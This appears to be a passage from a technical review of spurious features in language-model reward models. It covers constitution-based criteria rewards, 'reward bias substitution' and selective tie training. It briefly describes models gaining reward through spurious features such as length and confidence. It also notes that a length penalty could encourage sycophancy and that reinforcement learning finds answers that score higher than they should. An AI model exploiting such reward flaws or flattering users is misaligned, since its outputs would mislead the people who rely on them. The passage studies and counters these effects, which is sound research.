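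However, the training objective doesn't explain this result. When only one answer in a training pair had the phrase, that answer was preferred 94% of the time. The adversary could use such a predictive feature, so the objective pushes it out of the non-causal part. Only the limit on information then discourages the causal part from using it. An earlier method with that limit but no adversary lost 4.0 points. Yang and colleagues call a feature causal if it affects the true reward, but the loss can only measure whether the feature predicts the labels. On benign requests, x₁ and x₁x₂ predict the labels equally well.

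### Rewards built from written criteria

Developers can also decide in advance which features a reward may use. In *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) had a language model turn Anthropic's published constitution for its Claude models into 329 criteria, such as fulfilling the request, facilitating harm and overstating certainty. They used the 89 that varied enough in their experiments or that they wanted to adjust. A language model scores each answer on every criterion, and the reward is a weighted sum of the scores. They fitted the initial weights to rankings that a language model made with the constitution as a guide.

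This reward has degree 1 in the criteria, but a criterion can itself combine simpler features. If fulfilling a request and facilitating harm each score 0 or 1, the reward

fulfilment − 2 × facilitation of harm

prefers compliance on benign requests and refusal on harmful ones, just as x₁x₂ does. The list thus plays the same role as the feature z, which made the intended rule simple.

It also makes mistakes visible. For one of three models, Gemma 3 12B, the fitted weight on sycophancy was positive, although the constitution discourages sycophancy. Gaebler and colleagues replaced this weight with a penalty, used the new reward to select answers, and fine-tuned the model on them. The model's ratings of a text then depended much less on whether the user claimed to like it, even for a kind of text that was not in the training data.

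Another experiment tested whether leaving a feature off the list of criteria keeps it out of the reward. The researchers changed some preference labels on job recommendations to favour gender stereotypes. One criterion measured whether an answer treated people differently by gender, but none recorded which gender an answer steered towards which job. Language models trained with ordinary neural reward models picked up much of the bias, while those trained with the criteria-based rewards picked up little.

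An unlisted feature can still affect the reward if it correlates with a listed one, and the language model that produces the scores makes mistakes. The researchers also selected answers from fixed sets instead of using reinforcement learning, which searches harder for answers that score higher than they should.

### When another feature takes over

Suppressing one spurious feature can increase the influence of another, the effect that gives *Reward Bias Substitution* its title. This can happen when developers retrain a reward model without the suppressed feature. Suppose the preferred answer is longer in 70% of pairs and has more bullet points in 60%, and the longer answer has more bullet points in 75%. Moya and colleagues' formula for a linear reward gives bullet points no weight when length is available, because length already accounts for their correlation with preference. If length is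 removed, bullet points get half the weight that length had.

The language model's behaviour can shift even if the reward model's other weights don't change. Reinforcement learning with a penalty of strength β for drifting from the starting model makes an answer more likely in proportion to exp(reward/β). If the features of the starting model's answers follow a normal distribution and the reward is linear, this moves the average of feature j by

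(1/β) × sum over features i of (covariance of i and j) × (reward weight of i).

Suppose length and confidence each have variance 1 and a reward weight of 1, β is 1, and their correlation is −0.5 because hedging takes extra words. Training then raises both averages by 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. If developers remove the reward for length, training instead lowers average length by 0.5 and raises average confidence by 1, twice as much as before, even though the reward weight on confidence has not changed.

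A similar pattern appeared when researchers trained a three-billion-parameter Llama model against a Skywork reward model. They tried no length penalty and two strengths of penalty, with four random seeds for each. The table shows the results for no penalty and the stronger penalty.

| Measure | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
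| How well confidence separates right from wrong answers (0.5 is chance) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on open-ended factual questions | 56% | 41% |

Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at the level of the starting model, so the penalty caused the decline. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change, and sycophancy didn't clearly change either.

According to the paper, substitution requires spurious features that correlate with each other, so that pressure on one changes another, and that carry some information about quality. Because they carry this information, removing one can discard something useful. Both conditions are common in practice. In 14,375 answers from eight language models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be at fault, the answers that sided with the person were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after controlling for model and prompt.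 A length penalty could therefore encourage sycophancy in some settings.

Ordinary benchmarks can't rule out substitution. The paper proves that the same reward model, repair and test data can lead to success with one starting language model and harm with another, even though every benchmark score computed on the test data is the same. This holds even if the benchmark uses the true reward. Developers therefore have to examine the answers a language model gives after optimisation and measure features other than the one they targeted. None of the 30 published repairs that the researchers surveyed came with enough of this evidence to establish success.

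### Choosing which ties to add

Training on ties between equally good answers can reduce a reward model's reliance on many spurious features at once if the answers differ in all of them. Balancing the ordinary comparisons so that preferred and rejected answers have the same style on average is less reliable because, as *Style-Debiased DPO* (2026) points out, it doesn't remove the weight that style gets from its correlation with content.

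Selective Tie Learning, by Moya and colleagues, reduces the number of ties needed. Let m be the gap in score that a model trained on ordinary comparisons gives to a tied pair. Averaged over both possible winners, the tie pushes the gap towards zero with a strength of

½ · tanh(m/2).

Training on a tie has no effect if the model already scores the pair equally. A larger gap in scores produces a larger update, and it also suggests that the pair differs in the features the model wrongly relies on. If the spurious differences follow a suitable normal distribution, a small amount of tie training reduces this reliance by an expected amount proportional to m · tanh(m/2), where m is the gap. A pair with a gap of 2 is then expected to reduce it about 12 times as much as a pair with a gap of 0.5. The method therefore keeps the pairs with the largest gaps and trains a new model on them together with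 the ordinary comparisons.

The researchers tested this with DPO on a one-billion-parameter Llama model. One task was a version of the earlier hotel task. They made ties for it by replacing seven irrelevant details in the better hotel's profile. In the other task, the model chose the safer of two answers, and the safer one usually contained more emojis. The table shows accuracy when the test data reversed these correlations.

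| Task | 500 random ties | 500 selected ties |
|---|---|---|
| Hotels | 74.6% | 92.1% |
| Emojis | 59.3% | 68.4% |

For hotels, 300 selected ties did better than 750 random ones. Because the training method and starting model were the same, these gains support the view that missing evidence in the data had allowed the spurious preferences. But if some candidate pairs weren't tied, a large gap might reflect a real difference in quality, and the method would then select the pairs it should exclude.

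### Comparisons that settle the chatbot example

A comparison gives information only about terms that change sign between its two answers (the visibility rule). The four candidate rewards were x₁ (complying), x₃ (length), x₁x₂ (the intended rule) and x₂x₃. Adding a harmful request on which a long refusal is preferred to an equally long compliant answer can separate the intended rule from the other three. The reward x₁ ranks this pair incorrectly, x₃ and x₂x₃ score both answers equally, and only x₁x₂ ranks it correctly.

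But the network can also learn a mixture of these rewards that fits both comparisons. The table shows what the three-bit exponential network learns from different sets of comparisons if only its output layer is trained, starting from zero and reaching the maximum-margin solution. The last column, which should be positive, is the score of a short compliant answer to a benign request minus that of a long refusal, when the gap in each training comparison is 1.

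| Request | Preferred answer | Rejected answer | Gap on the test pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | long compliance | short refusal | 0 |
| Benign<br>Harmful | long compliance<br>short refusal | short refusal<br>long compliance | 0 |
| Benign<br>Harmful | long compliance<br>long refusal | short refusal<br>long compliance | −0.54 |
| Benign<br>Harmful | long compliance<br>long refusal | long refusal<br>long compliance | 0.76 |

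In the third row, the network still ranks a long refusal above a short compliant answer, although the data rule out every candidate except x₁x₂. The fourth row also has only two comparisons, but the two answers in each have the same length. The terms x₃ and x₂x₃ therefore have the same value for both answers, and their weights stay at zero. The two comparisons push the weight of x₁ in opposite directions, so their effects cancel, while both increase the weight of x₁x₂. The network ranks every compliant answer above every refusal on benign requests, and the reverse on harmful ones. Length still has a small effect through x₁x₂x₃. Repeating both comparisons with short answers removes this effect and makes the reward exactly proportional to x₁x₂.

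This depends on a network that represents length and compliance separately. In a pretrained model the two features may overlap, so learning about one changes the other, and the developers may already have many comparisons in which the longer answer wins. They would then need direct evidence that length doesn't matter. Six weights affect the ranking of answers to the same request, and each comparison constrains one sum of them, so determining all six takes at least six comparisons. For each kind of request, one comparison can be between answers that differ only in compliance, and two can be ties between answers that differ only in length, one between compliant answers and one between refusals. If judges pick the better answer equally reliably on benign and harmful requests, the reward that best fits these six comparisons is x₁x₂, up to its scale and a constant for each request.

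The network's bias still affects how long learning takes. With 100 features, the exponential network still learns to rank compliance and refusal correctly from the two comparisons in the last row of the table. But each step on one comparison undoes 98% of the progress on the other, and the gaps at first grow about 1/600 as fast as with three features.
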